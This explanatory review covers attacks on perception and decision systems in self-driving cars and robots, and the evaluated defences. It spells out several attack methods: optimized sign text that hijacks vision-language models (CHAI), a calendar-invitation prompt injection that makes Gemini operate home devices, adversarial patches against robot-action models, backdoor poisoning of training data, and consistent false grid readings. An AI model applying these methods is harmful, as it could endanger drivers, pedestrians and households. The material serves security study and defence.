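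The number of chances a car has to detect the sign, *n*, depends on its speed. If the car can recognize the sign from distance *d*, travels at speed *v* and needs time *t* to store a detection, then *n = d / (vt)*. A car covers 50 metres in about 22 seconds at 5 mph but in less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the slow approach on the parking roof gave the cars many more chances than they would have on an ordinary street. The same stickers might succeed more often at normal speed, although motion blur and fewer usable frames would also affect the result.

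Wang and colleagues let *p* vary with distance in the hiding formula. They measured how often printed attacks on stop signs worked in each five-metre range, this time against the research models the attacks were designed for. From these rates they calculated the chance of hiding the sign throughout the approach, averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and a range of storage times.

| Distance to sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
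|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Calculated for the whole approach | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 hides the sign almost perfectly from beyond 20 metres, but the car can still detect the sign as it gets closer. Expectation over transformation can produce this weakness because it maximizes average performance, so excellent results at one distance can make up for failures at another. To hide a sign from a car that stores its detections, the pattern must work well at every distance.

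Attacks that make a false object appear can transfer to other models better than attacks that hide a real one. SIB includes a hiding version and a version that makes a false stop sign appear. When the researchers prepared both on one model and tried them on six others, the calculated success rate was 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing. Refinements also matter less for appearing attacks. One published technique, which combines separate patterns for long and short distances in a single poster, raised an appearing attack's frame-by-frame success from under 70% to over 80%, but raised its calculated success over the whole approach only from 98.2% to 100%.

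These rates come from a formula, and Wang and colleagues did not try appearing attacks on the four cars. Their results show that spatial memorization cannot fully explain why the stickers failed, since all six stop-sign attacks failed on Car 1, which did not have the feature, while two worked every time on Car 2, which did.

Some attacks try to make a car misread a sign rather than miss it. Their success would depend on which detection the car keeps. If it keeps the first one, the sticker must work from far away. If later detections replace earlier ones, the car must keep misreading a speed limit, for example, until it is close to the sign. Wang and colleagues left this question for future research.

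### Stripes that upset stereo depth

A vehicle that detects an obstacle correctly can still misjudge its distance. Many robots and some vehicles measure distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two pictures, and the difference is larger for nearby objects. If *B* is the spacing between the lenses, *F* their focal length measured in pixels and *s* the shift between the pictures, the distance is

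*d = FB / s*

To find the shift, the software has to match each point in the left picture with the same point in the right one. Small marks and edges make most matches clear on an ordinary surface, but each stripe on a striped surface looks like its neighbours, so the software can match it with the wrong one.

A stereo camera with lenses 30 cm apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels would record a shift of 12 pixels between its two images for an obstacle 25 metres away. If the obstacle has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels in the images, shifts of 8 and 16 pixels match just as well, and these correspond to distances of 37.5 and about 19 metres.

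University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes research by Sara Rampazzi and colleagues with two universities in Japan. They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception system placed part of that vehicle closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small pattern in the right place could be enough. The researchers used simulations and a real vehicle at a controlled test site. The announcement does not give the size of the distance errors.

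The researchers found the same weakness across several sensors, and in both conventional matching algorithms and learned models. Ordinary fences can trigger it without an attacker because their stripes are regularly spaced, so Rampazzi regards it as a safety problem as well as a security problem. Her team developed software changes that deal with the ambiguous match itself, instead of training the models on more striped pictures.

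### Film and scratches on the sensor

An attacker who can touch a camera or LiDAR can alter the light before it reaches the sensor, so the attack works wherever the vehicle goes.

In August 2026, Marco Calipari and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich presented *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors* at VehicleSec, where it won the best-paper award. They used Direction Turning Film, a transparent material that bends light by a fixed angle. A sensor with the film over its lens or window receives light from a different part of the scene, but the software still processes the data as if the light came from the original direction.

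The researchers simulated the effect, measured it in a laboratory and then tested it on an autonomous research vehicle. According to their summary, published by USENIX, a shift of 20 degrees seriously impaired camera-based lane detection and LiDAR odometry, which uses scans to track the vehicle's own movement. If the whole view shifts by 20 degrees, an obstacle 25 metres straight ahead seems to be about 8.6 metres to one side, more than two lane widths. A vehicle that steers toward the middle of a displaced lane may enter the opposite lane.

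The film on the sensor only slightly affected the confidence of object detectors. The models still recognized cars and people, but the software put them in the wrong places. A monitor that treats low confidence as a warning sign could therefore miss the attack. Calipari and colleagues propose looking for optical traces of the film and for contradictions in the scene. Laskov (2026) notes in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker has to put the film on the sensor by hand, but that LiDARs and cameras are accessible from outside the car.

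A scratch can be even less conspicuous than a film. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) designed small scratches for a camera lens or its protective cover. A scratch has little effect in most light, but it scatters a bright, compact light such as a headlight into a streak across the picture. When the light comes from headlights on the car ahead, the streak appears near that car and moves with it.

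The attack targeted software that estimates depth from a single camera. One picture does not contain enough information to determine distance, so these models rely on learned clues such as outlines, shading and the place where an object meets the road. The streak alters those clues. Because the attacker cannot adjust a scratch after making it, He and colleagues optimized its shape over a sequence of driving frames, much as attackers use expectation over transformation to optimize a sticker. They scored each candidate by its effect on a substitute model's output and did not need gradients.

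On nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, the simulated scratches made cars seem up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. A car 25 metres ahead could therefore appear to be 34 metres away. At a closing speed of 14 metres per second, the estimated time to collision would rise from 1.8 to 2.4 seconds, above the 2-second braking threshold in the earlier example. Physical tests with scratched acrylic and glass covers also caused substantial depth errors. He and colleagues evaluated perception models but did not test whether a car would brake late.

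### Projected light and solid objects

Projected light, unlike a sticker, leaves nothing on the sign afterwards. He and colleagues list several versions in their review of earlier work. Attackers can:

- flash a laser or LEDs in time with a camera that records its picture row by row, which produces stripes;
- change the apparent colour of a traffic light with a laser;
- reflect infrared light off a sign, which some cameras record but people cannot see;
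- shine two bright lights at a stereo camera so that it calculates a false distance.

All of these attacks require a person or equipment to be present during the attack. An electronic display can provide similar control without a projector. In a VehicleSec paper, Namo Asavisanu and colleagues used digital licence plates to display changeable adversarial patterns. The patterns covered less than 6.2% of the plate and misled two licence-plate readers and a general-purpose vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text.

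LiDAR records shape, so a flat pattern has little effect on it. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, therefore changed the shape of solid objects, which affects the camera image and the laser points at the same time. Earlier attacks had targeted only one of the two sensors, while most production self-driving systems combined several. UC Irvine (2021) gave the example of a traffic cone designed to avoid detection, which an autonomous car might drive through.

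An ordinary mirror can mislead LiDAR without any optimization. It can send the laser beam sideways to another object and return the echo along the same path, which makes a phantom obstacle appear behind the mirror. If the beam never returns, the mirror itself or an obstacle behind it can go undetected. In work presented at VehicleSec, Selma Yahia and colleagues found that a mirror of 0.18 square metres, costing less than $60, could produce phantoms that software confidently classified as vehicles. They also found that such errors could lead to emergency braking in the Autoware driving software.

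### What transfers between models

Stickers and patches optimized against one detector depend partly on that detector's weights. They sometimes also work on other models because models trained for the same task often rely on similar visual features. Wang and colleagues tested hiding attacks on six other research models, and the attacks worked in 39.1% of individual measurements on average. The calculated rate fell to 12.6% when they took spatial memorization into account, which was still about twice the rate on the commercial cars.

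Published transfer rates did not predict which attacks would work on those cars. FTE had the highest published rate, 89.8%, but failed in all ten combinations, while RP2 had the lowest and succeeded in one. It was just as hard to predict which substitute model would work, since RP2 defeated car 2 only when prepared on Faster R-CNN, and SIB did so only when prepared on YOLOv5. Neither attack transferred from stop signs to speed limit signs, even on that car.

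Attacks on the geometry of a measurement are likely to transfer more widely because they depend less on any one model's weights. The University of Florida team found that a repeated pattern makes stereo matching ambiguous for a conventional algorithm as well as a neural network. A film that bends light changes the input to every model connected to the sensor. Systems may still respond differently, for instance if only one checks its camera's alignment.

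Poor transfer also offers limited protection against an attacker targeting a single car model. The attacker can rent one, as the researchers did, and try several patterns on it in private. Two of the six stop-sign patterns worked on car 2, so an attacker testing them one by one would have found a working pattern within five attempts.

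## Signs and patches against robots run by vision-language models

A conventional sign detector only sorts objects into fixed categories, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". A vision-language model (VLM) can also read text, so an attacker can write a message on a board and hold it up to the camera. If the model treats the message as an instruction, this is an *indirect prompt injection*, an attack that places text in data a language model will read.

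In some experimental robots, a VLM chooses the next action. It receives camera images and a prompt in which the developer describes the task, and it outputs a short text command such as "brake". Conventional control software then carries out the command.

### Why scene text can act as a command

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe such a model as

*y = f_L( f_V(I), f_T(p) )*

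Here *f_T* turns the prompt *p* into lists of numbers, and *f_V* does the same with the image *I*. The language model *f_L* processes both together and produces the reply *y*. The calculation does not label the numbers from the prompt as orders and those from the image as evidence. Training can make the model give more weight to the prompt, but developers cannot simply train it to ignore writing in the scene, because a car has to act on road signs.

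When a model misclassifies a sign, the planner receives wrong information about the road and may respond sensibly to it. An injected instruction can work even when the model perceives the road correctly. In one of Burbano and colleagues' tests, the model's written explanation mentioned the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, but the model then chose to drive forward, citing the attacker's sign. In another test, the model identified pedestrians on a crossing and still chose to turn towards them. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but these replies show that it had detected the danger. A monitor that checks only whether the car has detected the pedestrians would therefore miss the attack.

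### How CHAI designs a sign

CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI". The attacker can't touch the robot or see the model's weights, but can query the same model in advance and knows the prompt the robot uses. Developers sometimes publish such prompts, and other prompts leak.

Simply writing an order on a sign often fails. Two plain signs did not persuade a driving model to move while pedestrians were crossing, but one of them worked after the researchers changed its colours. CHAI therefore searches for a sign, described by *π*, that produces the attacker's chosen reply *y\** in as many images as possible:

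*maximize the number of images Iᵢ for which f(p, Iᵢ with sign π) = y\**

The search has two stages:

1. A second language model proposes short phrases. The program adds each one to the training images, records how often it works, and returns the results so that the next proposals can improve. This produces a list of about ten phrases.
2. The program tries random combinations of phrase and colours, keeps the most successful, and draws its next combinations from similar ones.

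The choice of words mattered most. Against GPT-4o in a drone-landing task, signs with optimized colours but a poor phrase succeeded 6.3% of the time, signs with a good phrase in plain colours 25.5%, and signs with both a good phrase and optimized colours 72.8%. Signs designed for one exact image succeeded 84.4% of the time on that image, but only 48.4% on new ones.

### What the signs achieved

Burbano and colleagues tested attacks on three tasks. In the first, a drone must choose between landing on an empty roof and a crowded one. In the second, a driving system called DriveLM answers a series of questions about six camera images before choosing an action. In the third, a system called CloudTrack helps a drone find a described vehicle, here a police car, and the attacker puts a false label on an ordinary car. The researchers used two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available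 InternVL2.5 8B. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer.

| Task and model | Images used to design the sign | New images, no sign | New images, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, GPT-4o | 72.8% | 0% | 71.4% |
| Landing, InternVL | 66.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| DriveLM, GPT-4o | 81.8% | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM, InternVL | 54.7% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| CloudTrack, GPT-4o | 92.0% | 0% | 91.0% |
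| CloudTrack, InternVL | 92.5% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

(Press accounts gave 68.1% for unsafe landings, lower than the paper's 72.8%.)

The success rates understate the gap between the models, because InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even without a sign. On new DriveLM images, the sign raised the rate of that answer by about 80 percentage points for GPT-4o and 18 for InternVL. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o being better at reading. If they are right, making a robot better at reading real signs also makes it more vulnerable to false ones. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so bystanders might not understand a sign's purpose.

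These rates come from just over a hundred images, taken from driving recordings and simulators. The team also ran the landing task as a continuous simulated flight. The drone always chose the safer roof when there was no sign. When the sign was present, it went to the hazardous roof in 92% of flights.

For a physical test, the researchers printed the signs on paper and placed one small robot car in front of another, varying the lighting and positions. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly ordered the rear car forward 4.3% of the time. This rose to 87.8% with a sign on the car in front and 92.5% with a sign beside it. The corresponding rates for InternVL were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. The percentages measure wrong commands rather than collisions, because the researchers evaluated photographs from the robot's camera.

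The tests did not include a deployed robotaxi or any other commercial vehicle. A commercial car may have separate braking software that overrides such a command. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may respond differently.

### Injected text in a calendar

The text can also arrive in ordinary data, without a camera. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrated this on Google's Gemini assistant, which can read a user's calendar and operate devices connected to Google Home. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with an instruction in its title. The attack then proceeds as follows:

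1. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming events, and Gemini retrieves the title along with the rest of the calendar.
2. The title is written to look as if the calendar data has ended and a genuine instruction has begun. It directs Gemini to wait for an ordinary reply from the user, such as a word of thanks.
3. The user replies, and Gemini operates a device in the home, for example by opening a motorized window.

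Because of the delay, an action that the user never requested happens after the user types something. The researchers told Google about the attacks, and Google added defences, including asking the user to confirm some sensitive actions before they happen.

The invitation stays in the calendar, so the attack has some of the persistence of malware. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) analyses a version that opened a video call and streamed video from the victim's camera. According to the paper, the instruction can take effect whenever the user asks about calendar events, though not reliably.

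### How a small change to an image disrupts a robot's movements

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written task directly into robot movements, without first producing a written decision for control software to interpret. For a robot arm, each movement is usually seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. Some models output one movement at a time, and others output a short series.

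If *xₜ* is the image at step *t* and *l* the written task, the model calculates a movement *aₜ*, which changes the state *sₜ* of the robot and its surroundings:

*aₜ = f(xₜ, l)*

*sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)*

*T* stands for the physics of the scene. The next image shows the new state, so an error in one movement affects the input for the next movement.

If a patch shifts every movement by one millimetre in a random direction along a line, the shifts partly cancel and typically leave the gripper about 1 cm off after 100 steps. If the shifts all go the same way, the error reaches 10 cm unless the model uses the images to correct it. A patch that stays in view can disturb these corrections too. The gripper may also reach a position unlike any in the training data, where the model performs poorly even without the patch.

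### Three patch studies from 2026

The patches in these studies are colour patterns optimized to make the robot move wrongly, and they contain no instructions. Adversarial stickers on road signs are optimized in a similar way, but to cause a wrong label.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an attacker who sees only the beginning of a task can disrupt the rest. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents patches that resemble ordinary pictures. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that was placed under the object the robot had to handle and tested on models it was not designed for.

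All three used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. The table gives task success rates, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Patch | Attacker's access | Success in simulation | Success on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial view | Internal data from the target model, and the task's first 30 images | 19% with the patch | Fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another |
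| Ordinary-looking | Only the target model's movements, in reply to many queries | 76.5% without the patch, 14% with it | One task, with no success rate |
| Under the object | Full access to a different model | 96.7% without the patch, 37.9% with it | Disrupted, with no success rate in the main paper |

The figures for the ordinary-looking patch apply to OpenVLA, a widely used open model, and those for the patch under the object are averages over four target models.

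Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence from a real robot. They ran 50 trials of each task with and without a printed patch 18 cm wide. Their method finds the part of the image that most influences the model's interpretation of the task, then optimizes a patch there to draw the model's attention away from the named objects and bend the gripper's path. Short, tightly constrained movements were harder to disrupt because the robot could often correct small errors before the end. The attack needs internal data from the target model, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether a patch made for one model works on another.

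Han and colleagues made patches with a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise step by step. They added some noise to an ordinary picture, then adjusted each step of its removal to push the robot towards a chosen action, such as staying still. When the attacker had the target model's weights, the attack made OpenVLA fail every simulated task. Without the weights, the attacker has to submit images and observe how the robot moves. The standard setting allows about 200,000 queries per patch, and the operator of a commercial service could notice and limit that many.

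Both studies count every failed task as a success for the attack, including those the robot would have failed anyway. Han and colleagues found that OpenVLA failed 23.5% of tasks without a patch, 39.5% with an ordinary picture in the patch's place, and 86% with the optimized patch. The optimization had a large effect, but part of the increase came from putting any unfamiliar picture in view. In their test on a real arm, the robot stopped when the patch appeared, resumed when someone removed it, and stopped again when it returned. This is good evidence that the patch caused the stops, but it came from a single task.

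Liu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of transfer. They designed their patch on one open model, FastWAM, without information from the other four. A patch of random colours reduced the average success rate of those four from 96.7% to 85.5%, and the better of two optimized patches reduced it to 37.9%. The patch transferred far better than the road-sign stickers did on commercial cars. However, all the models performed the same benchmark tasks in the same simulator, so the results do not show that the patch would transfer as well to different commercial robots.

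The patch was more effective under the object than elsewhere on the table. The five models completed between 26% and 50% of tasks with the patch under the object, and between 50% and 91% with it elsewhere. An attacker can also use placement to choose which part of a task fails. When Liu and colleagues put the patch under the second object in two-object tasks, the robots completed only 7 of 300 tasks. In about 90% of the failures, the robot had already handled the first object correctly.

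### Defences against false instructions and patches

Burbano and colleagues suggest removing writing from the camera image, checking the model's reply for injected commands, and training models to resist malicious signs, but they did not test any of these defences. A filter for commands could miss a false description, such as the label that made CloudTrack mistake an ordinary car for a police car. A robot could also accept instructions only from people it can authenticate. This is feasible in a home or a closed warehouse, but much harder on a public road, where a car may have to obey a construction worker it has never encountered.

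Another approach is to check the proposed action instead of the text. Feng and colleagues point out that filters for harmful language do not determine whether a movement is physically safe, and that an innocent-sounding instruction can cause a dangerous movement. They recommend comparing each plan with the limits of the robot and its surroundings, and adding runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor can override the model. In the robot-car test, a check using a separate distance sensor could have blocked the order to drive into the car in front. Such a check works less well when the wrong action is physically ordinary. A drone can follow the wrong car without breaking any speed or distance limit, so the check would need independent evidence of which car to follow.

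Developers can also limit what a deceived model can do. An assistant summarizing a calendar does not need permission to open windows, and a delivery drone could choose only from landing sites its operator has approved. Asking a person to confirm sensitive actions can work in a home, where a few seconds' delay is usually harmless, but not when a car has 1.8 seconds to brake.

The patch studies tested one kind of defence, simple changes to the camera image before the model processes it, and it barely helped. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the failure rate was 81.0% without a defence, 79.2% with image compression and 80.2% with blurring. Han and colleagues tried compressing the image, adding noise and reducing the number of colour levels. Even with the strongest compression, their patch made OpenVLA fail 90% of tasks and a second model, π₀-FAST, fail all of them.

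## Corrupting training data, maps and measurement streams

A patch or a forged signal works only while the machine is sensing it. An attacker can also corrupt data elsewhere, by adding false examples to a model's training set or by changing the readings and maps that a controller relies on.

Training data pass through many hands before they affect a machine.

| Step | What it contributes | Who can change it |
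|---|---|---|
| Field sensor | Recordings from cameras, LiDARs or robot arms | Anyone who can alter the scene or reach the sensor |
| Log | Stored recordings | The operator's staff, or an intruder in the upload service |
| Label | The right answer for each recording | Annotators, often at an outside contractor |
| Training set | A selection of labelled recordings, sometimes with public data added | Data engineers and the publishers of public datasets |
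| Model update | New weights, often adapted from another organization's model | Training engineers and the publisher of the original model |
| Deployed device | The installed weights, settings and calibration | The update service and maintenance technicians |

In a live measurement stream, a meter or a passing car makes a measurement, a network carries it to a control centre or map server, and software there combines it with others into an estimate for the controller. Someone with physical access can tamper with the meter, an intruder on the network can change the reading on its way, and the operator's staff can change the estimate. Ordinary users can also submit false reports to crowdsourced maps. A false live reading can take effect within seconds, whereas a false training example has no effect until the developer trains and installs the next model.

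### False readings that agree with each other

The control centre of a power grid estimates the state of the network from many meters. It has more meters than unknown quantities, so it can check the readings against each other. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can defeat this check. They used a simplified linear model of the grid:

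*z = Hx + e*

Here *z* is the list of meter readings, *x* the unknown state and *e* the meters' small random errors. The matrix *H* is a table of fixed numbers describing how each reading depends on the state, given the network's wiring. The control centre calculates the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings, then the residual *z − Hx̂*, the difference between the readings and those expected from the estimate. If the residual's overall size exceeds a threshold, it concludes that some readings are bad.

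Suppose an attacker adds false amounts *a* to the readings and chooses them so that *a = Hc*, where *c* is the desired error in the state. The meters now report what they would have reported if the true state had been *x + c*. The estimate becomes *x̂ + c*, and the new residual is

*(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂*

The two *Hc* terms cancel, so the residual is the same as before the attack, however large *c* is.

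For example, three equally accurate meters might measure *x₁*, *x₂* and *x₁ − x₂*. The true values of *x₁* and *x₂* are 10 and 4, and the attacker wants to raise the estimate of *x₁* by one unit.

| Readings changed | First meter | Second meter | Third meter | Estimate of *x₁* and *x₂* | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 and 4 | 0 |
| First only | 11 | 4 | 6 | 10.67 and 4.33 | 0.58 |
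| First and third | 11 | 4 | 7 | 11 and 4 | 0 |

If the attacker changes only the first meter, the readings contradict each other, because 11 − 4 is not 6. Each reading then differs from its predicted value by the same amount, 0.33, so the control centre can see that something is wrong but not which meter is at fault. Changing the third meter as well removes the contradiction.

Protecting any two of these meters would prevent the attack, since two correct readings determine both unknowns. On a larger grid, the operator would have to protect enough meters that their readings alone determine the whole state.

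Liu, Ning and Reiter tested the attack in simulations of standard test networks. The largest had 1,122 meters, and changing 10 of them was usually enough to introduce a chosen error into one part of the state.

An attack on a real grid would be harder. In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that the attacker must know the grid's current configuration, which changes with maintenance and outages and is normally available only in control centres. Many meters are in protected substations, and experienced operators might notice something odd. The linear model is also less accurate for large grids. But the attacker does not need to match *Hc* exactly. A mismatch increases the residual by at most the size of *a − Hc*, and this increase may stay within the margin the control centre allows for ordinary meter errors.

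Grid estimators follow fixed formulas, but any system that checks its sources only against each other has the same weakness. An attacker who controls enough of those sources can make their false data consistent. Stuxnet's replayed readings would probably have passed such a check too, because the malware had recorded them together while the plant was working normally.

Some attacks on self-driving cars coordinate interference at two points or on two sensors. *TwinIR* (2026) found that interfering with a car's view of the road at a single point can fail because the boundary on the other side preserves the road's shape, so it uses two coordinated points. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) proposes making a camera and a LiDAR detect the same false object. The attacker would have to estimate the relative position of the two sensors and deliver both false signals within the short time window in which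 the car combines their data.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

Data poisoning means corrupting the data from which a model learns. Crude poisoning makes the whole model less accurate, which the developer is likely to notice. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), early work in 2019 planted one in an image classifier by this method:

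1. The attacker adds a small visible patch to a modest share of the training images.
2. The attacker changes the labels of those images, for example from "stop sign" to "speed limit".
3. The developer trains the model as usual. The patch reliably predicts the false label, so the model learns this connection along with the correct ones.
4. After deployment, the attacker puts the patch on a real object.

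Ordinary accuracy tests miss the backdoor because the test images don't contain the trigger patch. The attacker can choose any trigger and train the model to respond to it, whereas the designer of an adversarial patch has to search for a pattern that works.

A backdoor's trigger can be an ordinary object. *6DAttack* (2025) describes a 2022 attack on lane detection in which traffic cones set off a backdoor that could send a car off the road or into the oncoming lane. In *BadDreamer* (2026), a rider in yellow makes a driving model predict a clear road ahead, so the planned path fails to avoid the rider.

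Disturbing a sensor can also activate a backdoor:

- *LaserGuider* (2024) uses a laser spot on a traffic sign, which the attacker can switch on just before the car's camera records the sign.
- *MOBA* (2025) uses a material that reflects LiDAR light in a distinctive way, causing the detector to shrink an object's outline or miss the object.
- *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) uses a sound played near the microphone. The attacker doesn't have to time it to match the rest of the recording.
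- *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) uses an electromagnetic or voltage disturbance of the chip running the model. Someone must have planted the backdoor earlier in the model's supply chain.

Checking the labels may not reveal the poisoning. *Mirage* (2026) adds points to LiDAR recordings but leaves every label unchanged. Testing triggers one at a time can also fail. In one attack from *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), a robot misbehaves only if it starts in a particular pose and its camera images contain a faint pattern. The training data also include examples in which the robot acts normally with only the pose or only part of the pattern.

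Developers who build on someone else's model can inherit a backdoor from it. *Safety in Embodied AI* cites research showing that one compromised image encoder, the component that turns pictures into numbers, can pass its backdoor to every system built on it.

### Poisoned demonstrations for robots

A robot model often learns from demonstrations, which are recordings of an arm performing a task along with the movements it made. Poisoning such a model is harder than poisoning an image classifier with mislabelled photographs because the attacker must make the robot produce a whole series of wrong movements.

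Studies conflict on whether poisoned demonstrations alone can plant a backdoor. In simulations, *BadVLA* (2025) found that ordinary data poisoning either ruined the robot's performance or had no effect when the trigger appeared. Its own method, which changes the training procedure, made the robot fail up to 100% of tasks when the trigger was present. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) succeeded by changing only the data. Its poisoned demonstrations reversed every movement, which gave the model a regular pattern to learn. Random movements were less effective and made the robot worse at its normal tasks.

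Guo and colleagues triggered their attack with a small change in the arm's starting position, so the attacker did not have to place anything in view. In their scenario, a maintenance technician sets this position during calibration.

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attempted a more difficult attack, using a backdoor meant to make the robot ignore its instruction and instead pick up an extra object and put it on a plate.

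| Experiment | Poisoned share | Trigger | Result with trigger | Normal task success without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, real arm | 10% | Starting position | Robot failed 89.5–98.3% of trials | 78.6–97.1% |
| Huang and colleagues, simulation | 1% | Extra object | Robot completed attacker's task in 86.4% of trials | 95.2% |
| Huang and colleagues, real arm | About 1% | Extra blue cup | Robot completed attacker's task in 57.5% of trials | 60.0% |

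The ranges in the first row cover five models and five tasks. Guo and colleagues' results were less consistent in simulation. On the longest tasks, two of the five models failed no more often with the trigger than without it.

The simulation result from Huang and colleagues is for one model on one set of tasks, and their average over four models and four sets of tasks was 78.2%. For the real arm, they used only two poisoned demonstrations per task alongside 200 clean ones. But the attacker had more access than the 1% figure suggests, including control of the training procedure and use of the model's internals to optimize the trigger object's surface, size and position. Without this optimization, the attack succeeded only 20.4% of the time in simulation.

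Further training on clean data did not remove the backdoor. After 5,000 more steps, the robot still completed the attacker's task in 73.4% of trials, down from 86.4%. Its success at normal tasks fell from 95.2% to 90.2%, so part of the drop in attack success may reflect a general decline in performance. Guo and colleagues tried to remove their own backdoor by pruning, which deletes parts of the network. With up to 10% of the network deleted, the trigger still caused failure in more than 90% of trials.

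### Maps, calibration and vehicle messages

Some self-driving cars build a detailed map of lanes and road edges from their own cameras as they drive. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that the models that build these maps tend to draw both sides of a road with the same shape. Even without an attack, one model drew symmetrical roads in 31 of 100 scenes where only one side of the road turned off, and another did so in 60.

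A flashlight or a printed patch at the roadside can strengthen this tendency. In tests on recorded driving data, attacks that removed turns from the map left up to 44% of targeted routes unreachable. Attacks that made a turn appear too early caused up to 27% of planned paths to run into a real road edge. Lou and colleagues also caused mapping errors in a test vehicle at five locations. They warn that a car might also upload its false map to a shared map. Training the models on more asymmetrical roads reduced the effect.

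An attacker could also send false reports directly to a shared map. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015) describes controlled experiments on the live navigation service Waze, which at the time could not reliably verify the positions phones reported. The researchers tested false road events and fake congestion, which can reroute drivers, and took precautions to avoid affecting real users.

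The software uses calibration data to account for how each sensor is mounted and to convert its output into distances and angles. A stereo camera, for example, calculates distances in proportion to the stored spacing between its lenses. If someone increases the stored value by 20%, a pedestrian 25 metres away appears to be 30 metres away. For a car travelling at 14 metres per second, the calculated time to collision rises from 1.8 to 2.1 seconds, above the 2-second braking threshold in the earlier example. The camera's distances still agree with each other because they are all wrong by the same factor, so only an independent measurement would reveal the error.

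In the closest experiment, Calipari and colleagues impaired lane detection with light-bending film. A false alignment value in the software should have much the same effect, but they did not alter the stored value.

Connected vehicles also broadcast their positions and speeds to other vehicles and to roadside equipment. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes how an attacker can alter messages on their way to a map server, or mount a Sybil attack by inventing many vehicles with false positions. In 2018 Qi Alfred Chen and colleagues simulated false broadcasts to a traffic-signal system that adjusts its timing to approaching vehicles. False data from a single vehicle increased total delay at the intersection by up to 68%.

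### Deliberate cases outside research

Stuxnet is the clearest documented case of falsifying measurements to cause physical damage, but it used malware and deceived conventional controllers. Crowdsourced traffic data have also been a target. In a 2020 stunt, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 phones through Berlin, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam.

No malicious backdoor in a deployed vehicle or robot appears to be publicly documented. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because a backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears. Even then, investigators could easily mistake the result for an ordinary recognition error.

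### What a signature proves

A device signs data by using a secret key to calculate a code from them. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those data. If an intruder on the network changes a signed meter reading, the check fails. The device also has to sign the time or a running number with each reading. Otherwise, an attacker could resend an old reading with its valid signature.

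But the signature doesn't show whether the data was already false when the device signed it. If the attacker in the three-meter example tampered with the first and third meters themselves, both false readings would carry valid signatures. The attack in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* alters the point cloud inside the LiDAR, so a LiDAR that signed its output would sign the false points. Authenticated messages between vehicles can prevent an outsider from posing as a registered car, but a registered car whose satellite receiver has accepted a forged signal will still sign the wrong position.

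### Limiting the damage from false data

A provenance record lists where each training example came from, who labelled or changed it, and which models were trained on it. If someone later discovers that a contractor poisoned the data, the developer can find the affected models and retrain them without that contractor's work. Restarting from weights that predate the poisoned data is safer than continuing from the compromised model, because much of the backdoor survived further training in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

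Guo and colleagues suggest that dataset owners could use a backdoor as a watermark. An owner would plant a secret starting position in the data, then check whether another developer's robot responds to it. This could reveal undisclosed use of the dataset, but it also leaves a hidden behaviour in the robot.

Provenance records do not show whether a demonstration is correct, so somebody still has to review the data. If a share *ρ* of a large dataset is poisoned and a reviewer checks *k* randomly chosen examples, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned example is

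*1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ*

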